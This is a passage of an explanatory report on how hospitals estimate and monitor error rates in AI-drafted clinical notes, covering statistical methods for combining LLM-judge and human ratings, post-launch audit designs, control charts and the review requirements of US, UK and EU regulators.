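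The estimator is called doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. The hospital sets the probabilities itself, so poor predictions can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it. As with any random sample, this holds only if reviewers review every selected note. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) deals with the harder case in which the human ratings come from a biased sample.

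*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a closely related method, which takes the average of the software's ratings and subtracts the average error that people find in a random sample of those ratings. In the example, the software's estimate of 8% is about 3.9 points too high, so the corrected error rate is 4.1%.

Taking weak software ratings at face value can make the estimate less precise than ignoring them. With 400 notes drawn at random from all 10,000, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, compared with 0.99 from the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by adjusting how much weight the software's ratings get. Here the best weight is about 0.39, which lowers the standard error to 0.84.

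That is the same precision as sampling the two groups in proportion to their size, because both methods use the same information. Liu and colleagues found that after they sampled from ten score groups, the best linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. For a hospital audit, grouping notes by score and weighting the results will usually be enough.

### How many human ratings are still needed

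Kim's main contribution is a formula for the number of human ratings. Let *n*\* be the number that would give the desired precision without software. Let *R*² be the share of the variation in human ratings that the software's ratings can predict, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If every item has the same chance of selection, the formula can be rearranged as

*n* = *N* / [1 + (*N*/*n*\* − 1)/(1 − *R*²)]

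In Kim's example, a study needs the precision of 200 human ratings and has 2,000 model ratings, with an *R*² of 0.70. The formula gives 2,000 / (1 + 9/0.3), or 64.5, so 65 human ratings are enough.

Adding more model ratings soon stops helping. The study would need 93 human ratings with 400 model ratings, and 61 with 20,000. The number of human ratings can never fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here and would be zero only if the software predicted human ratings perfectly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) similarly concludes that, when language models are ranked with an imperfect judge, inference stays reliable only if people keep rating a share of the outputs.

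#### Rare errors

An *R*² of 0.70 is optimistic for rare, serious errors. In the hospital example, the flags match the human verdicts on 94% of notes, but *R*² is 0.28 because, as with VeriFact, most of the agreement is on text without errors. At that *R*², using the flags could reduce 200 human ratings to no fewer than 144.

*R*² also falls as errors become rarer. If 1% of notes had a serious error and the software kept the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, *R*² would drop to about 0.10 and the minimum would rise to 181. The omission-detection pipeline described earlier caught 24.6% of omissions with a 2.7% false-alarm rate. Its *R*² would be about 0.09 even if 10% of notes had an omission.

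*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its ratings can reduce the number of human ratings needed by more than half. For a yes/no check of notes, this limit applies to any software that mislabels at least as many notes as contain an error. The software in the example mislabels 5.7% of notes, and only 4.1% contain errors, so the limit applies. The rarer errors are, the more accurate software has to be to avoid the limit. If 1% of notes contained errors, it would have to label more than 99% of notes correctly.

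The limit assumes that people rate a simple random sample. Reading extra flagged notes can improve on it, because reviewers learn more about the group where errors are common. Splitting the 400 readings evenly between flagged and unflagged notes gives an estimate as precise as about 800 random readings would, and the best split is equivalent to about 925. When errors are rare, software is therefore more useful for choosing which notes people read than for correcting the average afterwards.

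### Dividing human ratings between groups

Software may predict human ratings well for one kind of text and badly for another. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, in which *R*² is 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, people would need to rate at least 94 items, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second.

Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 102 ratings, so the saving is only about 8%. Across the cases Kim tried, the largest saving was 12.9%, when *R*² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it was barely 2%. A poor split between the groups can require far more ratings. Taking 150 from the first group and 45 from the second also reaches the target, but that is 195 in total.

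These savings are small partly because Kim's formula assumes that human ratings vary equally in both groups. Ratings vary much more among flagged notes, 40% of which have a serious error, than among unflagged notes, 1% of which do, so dividing the readings well between these two groups matters more.

*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) gives a rule that allows for this difference by assigning more human ratings to groups where the software's errors vary most. These are not necessarily the groups where the software is most often wrong. For instance, if it wrongly flagged every note from one clinic, a few human ratings would be enough to correct the estimate for that clinic.

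Liu and colleagues found that changing the split as results come in can make a simple analysis misleading. When early ratings determined where people looked next, and the analysis pooled all the ratings, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. Unless a statistician has planned for such changes, it is safer to set the split before anyone starts reading.

### When the plan rests on wrong assumptions

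A hospital has to estimate *R*² from a pilot before it can use Kim's formula. If the pilot suggests 0.70 but the true value is 0.40, the 65 human ratings give the precision of about 106 ratings instead of the planned 200. The estimate is still unbiased, but its margin of error is over a third wider than planned. This is a serious risk when errors are rare, because a pilot of 100 random notes from the example would include only about four faulty ones. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low *R*² or checking a range of values. Planning for an *R*² of 0.50 would require 106 human ratings.

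Scoring software that worked well on one scribe's notes may work badly after the scribe is updated. Dorner and colleagues note that an automated judge's agreement with the truth can depend on which model it evaluates. It can also vary within one model's output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that a single sensitivity and false-alarm rate can average over easy and difficult cases, and suggests estimating both rates separately for groups of cases with different levels of judge confidence.

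The two-stage design still works after such changes as long as people rate a new sample from each batch. Relying on old measurements is riskier. Suppose the hospital stops reading notes and estimates the error rate from the share flagged, using the 78% sensitivity and 5% false-alarm rate from its last audit. If an update then raises the false-alarm rate to 7% while the true error rate stays at 4.1%, the hospital would calculate an error rate of nearly 7% and wrongly conclude that the notes had become much worse.

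Even when the old measurements are still correct, prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples than this kind of conversion, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

Kim's method assumes human ratings are correct, so it estimates what reviewers would find if they read every note. If reviewers catch only 60% of serious errors in both flagged and unflagged notes, the true number in the example is about 690 notes, not 412. The undercount will be larger if reviewers read unflagged notes less carefully because they expect them to be fine.

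The NHS study was open to this kind of bias. A single clinician judged every case while looking at the model's answer, and Normand and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflated agreement. In the full study of 277 patients, the clinician agreed with the model in 95.7% of cases on whether there was a problem. The team reran the model and calculated that its new verdicts would have matched the clinician's about 88% of the time. They treat the 7.9-point gap as the minimum effect of seeing the model's answer.

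That calculation probably overstates the effect. Either run can be wrong, so two runs match each other less often than each matches the right answer. If they match 88% of the time, each could be right up to about 93.5% of the time. That leaves a gap of only about two points, which could be due to chance. The design is still a weakness, because nobody knows what the clinician would have concluded without seeing the model's answer.

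A hospital can easily avoid the problem by mixing flagged and unflagged notes in one queue and hiding the flags until reviewers have recorded their verdicts. Reviewers who are only correcting errors can see the flags from the start. If their reviews will also be used to estimate the error rate, they can give a verdict first, then see the flag and correct anything they missed. The estimate should use only the first verdict for every note, because a second look at only the flagged notes would raise the error count only in that group.

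## How do hospitals audit the text after launch?

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 clinic notes. They checked 356 of these drafts (4.7%) for errors, each assessing notes from their own visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes the physicians' short survey. The survey covered four types of error, and the physicians rated each one from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it).

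| Error | Notes affected | Notes with a severity of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination (something nobody discussed) | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion (something said at the visit but recorded or attributed wrongly) | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Of the 356 notes, 19 (5.3%) had at least one serious error, rated 4 or 5, and some had more than one. One contained an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. If these notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error this serious.

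The sample may not have been typical, because the physicians had volunteered for the pilot. The team asked each physician to assess 20 notes, 620 in all, but most returned fewer despite repeated reminders. If they skipped the survey on their busiest days, the sample leaves out the visits where an AI scribe might perform worst.

Self-review probably hid some errors too. The physicians worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. The survey defined an omission as information the physician would have included, so a detail that the scribe left out and the physician forgot didn't count. Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to enter their ratings, which excludes any time for checking the note.

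### Outside reviewers and users

Stanford's MedAgentBrief pilot also relied on feedback from its users. Physicians used AI text in 219 of 384 discharges. They gave detailed safety feedback on 88 of the 219 summaries they used (40%) but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use (7%). They may have rejected some of the unused summaries because of errors.

TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that two independent investigators immediately reviewed the one summary rated as likely to cause moderate harm and decided that the instruction in question posed no risk. Hospitals should recheck some of the lower harm ratings as well as the higher ones, because rechecking only the higher ones can lower the count of serious errors but never raise it.

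Researchers in London avoided self-review by giving summaries of hospital stays to doctors who didn't know who had written them. Imperial College London says the study covered 1,294 past stays, half with a summary by GPT-4o mini (a small, older OpenAI model) and half with the clinician's original. Twelve doctors judged whether they would sign each summary. They approved 92% of the AI summaries and 70% of the clinicians' with at most minor changes.

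The doctors also scored the potential harm from missing or incorrect information. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of AI summaries and 45.1% of clinicians' summaries scored 3 or more in the section on the patient's stay. These results favour the model, but they also show that approval is a poor measure of risk. If 92% of the AI summaries were approved and 26.2% had a high harm score, at least 18% were approved despite a high score. Some of those errors may have needed only a minor change, such as correcting one dose, but somebody would still have had to notice them.

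The London study is an example of a careful check before launch, but it did not test how the drafts perform in use. It used hospital stays from 2022 and 2023, half of which lasted three days or less, and no doctor signed an AI summary for a patient who was going home.

Average scores can also hide bad documents. Mehri and colleagues report that eight clinicians at the Dutch hospital that uses Epic's tool scored 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were AI-generated. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both kinds, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's, and nine AI summaries (3.1%) were rejected. A hospital should also record how many documents a reviewer would refuse to sign.

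In an Australian trial of an AI scribe, an expert check and a staff survey gave very different results. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, followed 100 clinicians on the Gold Coast through 7,499 consultations. Before launch, one senior clinician on the project team compared 18 AI notes with transcripts and gave them an average of 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination. Of the 43 staff who answered a survey after using the scribe, 47% said they had seen it hallucinate, including invented drug allergies and blood pressure readings.

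The two results are compatible. If 2% of notes contained a hallucination, a sample of 18 notes would have a 70% chance of containing none. The clinicians used the scribe an average of about 75 times each, so even at a rate of 0.8% per note, 47% of them would see at least one hallucination. The hospital can use the survey to learn which kinds of hallucination to look for, but not how common they are.

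### Audits by software

Some hospitals use software to check far more text than people could read. Stanford's ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in a chat window, had 23,000 sessions in its first three months. To monitor it, Shah, Ambers and colleagues apply a method adapted from VeriFact to a 10% sample of sessions (*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, 2026). They estimate that a summary contains, on average, 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradict it.

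Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that a seven-hospital system checked summaries from an Epic tool in a similar way. The checking software split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements and flagged 11.8% of them, or about seven per summary. In a validation test, its judgments matched physicians' on 97% of statements, but the test covered only five summaries. The evaluation also found that the Epic tool had used an average of just 5.8% of the patient's available notes. This measure is useful because claim-by-claim checks can't detect omissions.

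At Salford Royal Hospital in England, clinicians graded an average of 47 discharge summaries a month from 2017 to 2021, as part of a project to improve the summaries that staff wrote. Grading took an estimated 8 minutes 35 seconds per summary, or nearly seven hours a month. Hudson and colleagues trained a model on these grades and applied it to 1,000 summaries a month. An apparent dip in quality at the end of 2019 disappeared in the larger sample, so it was probably due to chance.

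This is a strong argument for larger samples, but the model can't replace an audit of AI drafts. It read the summary without the chart, so it could judge whether an instruction was clear but not whether the dose was right. Its accuracy was also lowest on medication changes, at 85.4%. Clinicians had graded 90.3% of those entries as perfect, so a model that labeled every entry perfect would probably have scored higher.

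### Edit rates, ratings and complaints

The easiest signal to collect is the edit rate, the share of a draft's words that clinicians change. At UC Davis, the scribe's vendor counted the words that physicians added, replaced or deleted, and divided the total by the length of the final note. The median was 9%, and physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

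A low edit rate doesn't show whether the drafts were good or the review was careless. The physician who changed 1.9% of the words may have had excellent drafts or may have barely read them. The rate also doesn't measure how important a change is. In a 300-word note, changing "continue metformin" to "stop metformin" counts as 0.3%, while rewording a correct paragraph could count as 20%.

The evidence supports this caution:

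- Ear, nose and throat doctors at UC Davis changed a median of 34.4% of the words in 21 notes, yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts that they assessed.
- The AI summaries that Small and colleagues tested needed less editing than the physicians' summaries, but ended up with more fabrications.
- On the Gold Coast, notes in specialties such as endocrinology needed more changes, because doctors added history from the record that nobody had mentioned during the visit.

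High edit rates don't guarantee careful checking either, as the missed abbreviations in the paediatric trial show.

Changes in the edit rate are more informative than its level. If every clinician starts editing more in the week after an update, the drafts have probably become worse, or at least less to their taste. If one doctor makes fewer and fewer edits over six months while colleagues edit as much as before, that doctor may have stopped reading the drafts. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes for this reason. In either case, someone has to read a sample of the notes to find out why the rate changed.

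ChatEHR users can rate its text with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Stanford analyses the ratings by task. A written complaint submitted with a thumbs-down can help identify a specific fault. The share of thumbs-up ratings is much less useful, because users can approve a text whose errors they missed, and those who discard a bad draft may not rate it.

Hospitals should investigate incident reports of harm immediately, but the number of reports depends on how many errors staff notice and how willing they are to report them. A fall from ten reports a month to two could mean that the notes have improved or that tired staff are noticing or reporting fewer errors. After a serious report, the hospital should search other notes for the same error, since the same template or prompt may have produced it many times.

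**Patient complaints.** A patient may be the first to notice that their history mistakenly includes a spouse's transplant. Patients are less likely to notice that a summary leaves out a blood test they didn't know they needed. Ekstrom recommends adding brief questions to patient surveys, which at least reaches people who wouldn't complain unprompted.

### Draft, signed text and source

To find out whether sign-off works, an auditor needs the draft, the signed text and the source for the same visit. Most of the programmes above had only some of these. The Gold Coast team, for instance, compared 18 drafts with transcripts and 21 different drafts with the signed notes. The second comparison gave a word-overlap score of 0.58, which is not the share of notes that clinicians left unedited and doesn't show which errors they corrected.

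Auditors can't tell whether a note is accurate from the signed text alone. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice*, two outside physicians rated signed notes from before and after the introduction of an AI scribe, without knowing which were which. They had no access to the patient's record or the scribe, so they could compare how clear and well organised the notes were but couldn't check whether the statements in them were true.

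With all three documents, the auditor can sort each important fact into one of four groups.

| Draft compared with source | Signed text compared with source | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | No error |
| Wrong | Correct | The clinician corrected the draft |
| Wrong | Wrong | The error got through sign-off |
| Correct | Wrong | The clinician introduced an error, or knew something the source didn't contain |

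Suppose that 8 of 100 drafts contain a serious error and 5 of the signed notes still do. If an update later reduces the number of drafts with errors to 5 while the number of signed notes with errors stays at 5, the scribe has improved but clinicians have stopped catching its errors. An audit of signed notes alone would not detect either change.

The hospital has to store each draft when the tool produces it, because it can't rely on recreating the draft later. When the seven-hospital system generated 385 summaries twice, only 32.7% of the pairs had identical text and 37.9% had the same meaning.

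For visit notes, the source is the audio, or at least the transcript. Keeping every recording for months would create a large store of private conversations. The hospital can draw its sample every day, keep the recordings of sampled visits until reviewers finish, and let the rest expire as usual. If it audited 100 of 20,000 notes, it would keep 0.5% of the recordings longer than usual. The retention period depends on local law and what patients have agreed to.

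An auditor of discharge summaries needs to know what was in the chart when the model ran. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that many items missing from Stanford's drafts were events that happened after the overnight run. Without a time stamp, an auditor would blame the model for ignoring a note that didn't yet exist. The patient still needs that information in the signed summary, but the remedy is to run the tool later in the day, not to change the prompt.

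If no source remains, Ekstrom suggests that clinicians write or dictate a brief version of about one note in 20 before reading the AI draft. This can reveal omissions they would miss if they read the draft first. But it depends on the clinician's memory, so it can't replace an outside check.

### A monthly audit

A hospital could repeat the following audit every month:

1. Draw 100 drafts at random from the tool's log, including drafts that clinicians discarded.
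2. Retrieve the source, the stored draft and any signed text for each one.
3. Have a reviewer who wasn't involved in the visit compare the draft with the source, and then the signed text with the source, using the same written review standard each month.
4. Ask a second reviewer to confirm every serious error and to recheck a few notes that the first reviewer passed.
5. Correct any errors in patients' records and tell the clinicians concerned.
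6. Plot the share of drafts and the share of signed texts with a serious error on separate charts.

The log should also record failed drafts. In an earlier Imperial study, the default content filter blocked some patients' records because it classed their language as violent (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*). An audit that samples only finished drafts would miss this problem, which could affect victims of assault more than other patients.

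Reviewers in that study took about ten minutes per summary. At that pace, reviewing 100 summaries a month would take about 17 hours, plus the time to check the signed versions. For 3 of the 9 summaries in the final test, the reviewers said they would need to ask the treating team, because the notes didn't contain enough information. The audit form therefore needs a "can't tell" option so that reviewers don't have to guess.

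#### Reading the control chart

Even if nothing changes, the number of faulty notes in a random sample will vary from month to month. A control chart shows the monthly results with limits that separate ordinary variation from a probable change. If the usual error rate is *p* and reviewers check *n* notes a month, the standard upper limit is

*p* + 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If 5% of notes are usually faulty and reviewers check 100 a month, the upper limit is 0.05 + 3√(0.05 × 0.95/100), or about 11.5%, so the hospital would investigate if reviewers found 12 or more faulty notes. The lower limit is below zero, so even a month in which they found none wouldn't count as evidence of improvement.

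The table gives the chance that a single month's result will exceed the upper limit.

| True error rate | 100 notes a month | 300 notes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 7% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% | about 75% |
| 15% | 84% | over 99% |

If a hospital reviews 100 notes a month, the chart gives a false alarm only about once in 20 years, but the hospital can easily miss a real deterioration. If the rate of serious errors doubled from 5% to 10%, the chart would take an average of 3.4 months to show it. By then, in a hospital with 20,000 notes a month, about 3,400 extra notes would contain a serious error.

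A rise from 5% to 7% is harder still to detect. Even if the hospital pooled a year's 1,200 notes, the measured rate would have only slightly better than an even chance of exceeding the limit. The hospital could lower the limit, for example from three standard errors to two, and accept more false alarms. This is probably worthwhile when a false alarm adds only a few hours of reading.

The chart's limits also depend on a reliable baseline. If 5 of the first 100 sampled notes are faulty, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the hospital should set the baseline from several months of stable results. A chart that stays within its limits only means that the error rate hasn't clearly changed. If the usual rate is unacceptable, the hospital has to act without waiting for an alarm.

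### When to do an extra audit

A monthly chart reacts slowly, so a hospital shouldn't wait for it after a known change. It should audit an extra sample of the affected notes whenever there is a new model version, prompt, template, specialty, language or data source. The differences between prompts in the study by Asgari and colleagues show that a template change can matter as much as a new model.

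For each automated task, Stanford keeps a set of test cases with answers approved by clinicians. The team reruns the set whenever a vendor updates or retires the model. It also periodically extracts some of the same patients' data again, which can reveal that a change in the record system has stopped some information from reaching the model. These tests can catch a fault before any patient is affected, but they cover only the cases in the set, so hospitals still need to check a sample of real notes after launch.

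Some vendors may change the model without telling the hospital or showing a version number in the product. Carenzo and colleagues warn about version changes made by vendors and call for version control and continuing checks. A hospital can ask for a contract that requires advance notice of model changes. Until it has one, it can run the same test recordings through the scribe every week.

The same tool can write different text on each run, so a different draft doesn't prove that the vendor has changed anything. The hospital should run each recording several times and compare the number of errors, not the wording. If running 20 recordings five times each normally produces about four missing allergies and now produces 15, something has probably changed. The hospital should also record the date and time of every draft so that it can later look for a sudden shift in errors, even if nobody announced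 an update.

### Who can stop the tool?

At UC Davis, an AI oversight committee helped design the survey, and Stanford has a hospital-wide process for approving and monitoring AI tools. A committee is well placed to set the rules, but it may not meet for weeks, so a hospital also needs a named clinician, with a deputy, who can turn the tool off the same day without the vendor's agreement. That person should be able to turn off drafting for a single template or clinic, because they may hesitate to shut it down everywhere over a fault in one place.

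The rules can be simple. For example, the hospital could suspend a template after one confirmed error that harmed a patient, and audit 300 more notes within a week if a result is above the control limit. Any clinician should be able to refuse a draft and write the note themselves. The hospital also has to keep enough staff time and working templates for everyone to write their own notes, or the person in charge will be reluctant to stop a faulty tool during a busy clinic.

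Before turning the tool back on, the hospital should test the fix on the cases that failed and on a new random sample, sized with the detection formula. If the fault affected 5% of notes, the sample should contain 59 notes, and none should have the error.

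## What do regulators and accreditors require of human review?

Official guidance on AI scribes generally calls for a clinician to check every draft. It rarely specifies how many errors that check should catch, how long it should take or how many documents someone else should audit. US law is far more specific about cervical screening, setting both a workload limit and a minimum rate of rechecking.

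### Accreditation guidance in the US

The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) develops good practice with health systems, technology companies and patient groups. In September 2025 they jointly published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. This voluntary guidance mainly addresses how a hospital oversees its AI tools, not how a clinician reads a draft.

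The guidance recommends that hospitals monitor tools in proportion to risk, based on how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly. Tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks, while those that help with documentation "can be checked periodically". The guidance doesn't define "periodically", specify a sample size, or set an error rate at which a hospital should act.

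Putting documentation in the lower tier is questionable. The next doctor may prescribe from a discharge summary, so by the guidance's test a wrong dose in one is very close to a decision about a patient. A hospital could reasonably use that test, rather than the assigned tier, to decide how to review documentation.

The advice on vendors is that a hospital should ask, before buying a tool, whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that represents local use. After launch, the vendor should tell the hospital about model changes so the hospital can run an unscheduled check.

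The duty to sign each note comes from older rules, such as Medicare's conditions for hospitals, which require the person responsible for a service to authenticate each entry in the record. An electronic signature is enough, and it doesn't show how carefully the person who approved the text read it.

In June 2026 CHAI released playbooks to put the guidance into practice, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the playbooks cover eight topics, including risk assessment, suppliers and training, and each hospital interprets them for its own setting. The certification covers five areas, including monitoring. It applies to hospitals and health systems and does not validate individual products, so a hospital's certification is not evidence that its scribe is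 accurate. The outlines of the playbooks and the certification do not include a sampling rate, a minimum sensitivity or a limit on reviewers' workload.

### Checking every note in England

NHS England's guidance is clearer about reviewing individual notes. *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, tells organisations to make sure users review and approve any output before further action. *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, which covers data protection and records, says that users must check the notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review". If the scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may also need to check the translation.

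The text must be accurate, and users must correct any errors before it enters the record. Neither document specifies whether to check the note against memory, the transcript or the recording, or how many minutes a meaningful review takes.

Under the first document, an organisation should carry out ongoing audits of clinical documentation and review incident reports and system performance. It should collect and analyse its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also needs a named clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a check that the product works for people with different accents. These requirements are sensible, but an organisation that audits only ten notes a year could claim to meet them.

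The advice on recordings can also hinder an audit. Once a clinician has signed the summary, the organisation may delete the audio and transcript unless it needs them to monitor safety and accuracy. The suggested script for patients is less flexible, because the clinician promises that the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate". A hospital that keeps recordings for a random sample of visits would have to change that script.

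### Medical-device law

#### The UK

On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, clarified which scribes count as devices. Under MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), whether a scribe is a device depends on the purpose the manufacturer states in its instructions, labels and advertising.

Of the nine example products in the guidance, five are not devices. These transcribe a consultation, summarise it, organise it into structured lists, suggest codes for conditions mentioned aloud, or draft letters and discharge summaries, and a clinician reviews the output of each. The other four are devices because they suggest diagnoses, act without review or come with medical claims. One of the four does the same job as the summarising product, but it is a device because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides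 diagnosis and treatment planning".

Another example is a scribe that saves its output to the record without review and also orders tests by itself. Because this scribe does both, the example doesn't show how the MHRA would treat one that only skipped the review.

Clinician review therefore helps to keep a scribe outside device law, but the guidance sets no standard for that review and leaves the safe use of non-device products to the NHS. In a letter sent the same day, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England asks hospital boards to ensure that users review, validate and approve the text before anyone relies on it for care. It also asks boards to have contracts that let them audit compliance and deal with changes, including the vendor's model updates.

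In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry body techUK welcomed the regulatory clarity. But the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that a summarising scribe does more than record, because it selects which information is important enough to include. The college also objects that similar products could face different rules depending on how companies market them. Under the previous NHS policy, suppliers had to register their products as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, to join the NHS list of scribe suppliers.

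Losing that registration affects monitoring more than testing. Manufacturers declare Class I status themselves. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission, an independent body that advises the government, found that this left limited understanding of many products' risks and benefits. But a device manufacturer has a legal duty to monitor its product after sale and report serious incidents. When a scribe falls outside device law, its manufacturer has neither duty, so the hospital's own audits become more important.

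#### The US

In 2016, before today's language models existed, Congress excluded some software from the medical device law that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. The exclusions cover software for administrative support and, under certain conditions, for electronic patient records. These conditions include that health professionals, or people they supervise, created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records, and that the software isn't meant to interpret them for diagnosis or treatment. Companies generally treat AI scribes that only document a visit as outside device regulation.

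A separate exclusion covers some decision-support software, but only if the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. A scribe that suggested diagnoses would have to meet this condition or be regulated as a device. The FDA revised its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026.

These rules determine whether the FDA regulates a product. They do not require a doctor to check every visit note or a hospital to audit a sample. This may change, as RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October 2026 US and UK officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI.

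#### The EU

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor how the system works.

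The Act does not require a person to read every output of a medical system. Article 14's only numerical rule is that at least two people must confirm a match made by certain biometric identification systems.

Many scribes may never come under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Medical software is high-risk mainly when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by an outside body. A product sold purely for documentation may not meet that test. For scribes that do meet it, the original start date was August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028. On either timetable, a hospital buying such a scribe in late 2026 can't yet rely on the article's human oversight requirements.

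### State laws that depend on review

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that a clinic produces with generative AI. These messages must include a disclaimer that AI generated them and instructions for reaching a person. The clinic can omit both if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message.

AB 3030 lets clinics choose between human review and disclosure, though it is sometimes described as requiring review. A clinic that reviewed 10% of its AI messages could send those without the disclaimer and the other 90% with it. The law doesn't define a proper review, so a clinician who glances at a draft for two seconds may remove the patient's only warning that AI wrote it. Physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues approved many faulty replies, so cursory review could leave some patients worse informed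 without making their messages much safer.

Texas's SB 1188 (2025) is stricter but narrower. A practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis, including for recommendations based on the patient's record, must review all records created with AI. The review must follow the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

| Rule or guidance | Who reviews? | Every document? | Standard for the review | Monitoring |
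|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI | The hospital checks the tool | No rule for individual drafts | Set by the hospital | In proportion to risk |
| NHS England | The scribe's user | Yes | Accuracy | Ongoing audits and incident reviews |
| MHRA | A clinician, in the examples of non-devices | Assumed | None | None for non-devices |
| FDA | Nobody named for visit notes | No rule | For excluded decision support, the basis must be open to review | Only for regulated devices |
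| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Trained people assigned by the hospital | No rule | Able to understand and override the system | By the manufacturer and the hospital |
| California AB 3030 | A licensed or certified professional | Only messages without a disclaimer | "Read and reviewed" | None |
| Texas SB 1188 | The practitioner using AI for diagnosis | Yes | The medical board's record standards | No audit required |

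None of these texts sets a sampling rate, a minimum sensitivity for reviewers or a maximum workload. They also don't specify when review of every document could give way to review of a sample, whereas Utah's agreements on AI prescribing do.

### What counts as checking a note?

Guidance from other countries has the same gap. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents in English, of which 13 dealt directly with AI scribes and 61 with related subjects such as privacy and medical devices. Atiku uses "drafting fiction", without implying deceit, for the convention that AI text is only provisional until a clinician approves it. The concern is that approval turns a draft into a trusted record even if the clinician had no realistic chance to check it.

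Checking by the clinician was the central safeguard in the scribe guidance, but the documents describe it differently:

- An Australian digital health institute tells clinicians to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete".
- Ontario's privacy commissioner wants the software to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure until someone has verified it.
- A leaflet for patients in Devon simply promises that clinicians will "always review the notes".

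Ontario's version is the easiest to enforce, because a hospital can see from its system whether a note has been approved, though not whether anyone read it.

Few of the scribe documents say how long careful review should take or how clinics should protect that time. They call for monitoring and training, but don't consistently specify which error measures to use, what deterioration should trigger action, or how to test whether a clinician is competent at checking. This lack of detail is harder to excuse given a testing report from south-west England, which found errors in summaries from every product tested and accuracy that changed as suppliers updated their software.

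Atiku coded all the documents alone and, on rereading, removed 344 of 714 initial judgments about which topics a document covered. Another researcher might group the documents differently. This is less of a problem for the main finding, because it is easy to check whether a document gives a time limit or sample size. But the analysis excluded advice from membership bodies such as the British Medical Association, which may be more practical. The search also ended in May 2026, so Atiku describes the UK position on medical devices before the MHRA's July guidance.

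Many errors can remain even when clinicians are required to check every note. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as at UC Davis, and clinicians correct half of them, a hospital with 20,000 notes a month would still add about 530 notes with serious errors to the record each month, while truthfully reporting that a clinician had reviewed every note.

### Errors found by patients

The NHS in England uses 27 different AI scribes, according to the news report *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, gave examples of errors by AI scribes in August 2026. One patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, because the scribe had dropped the first word of the test result, "null demyelination".

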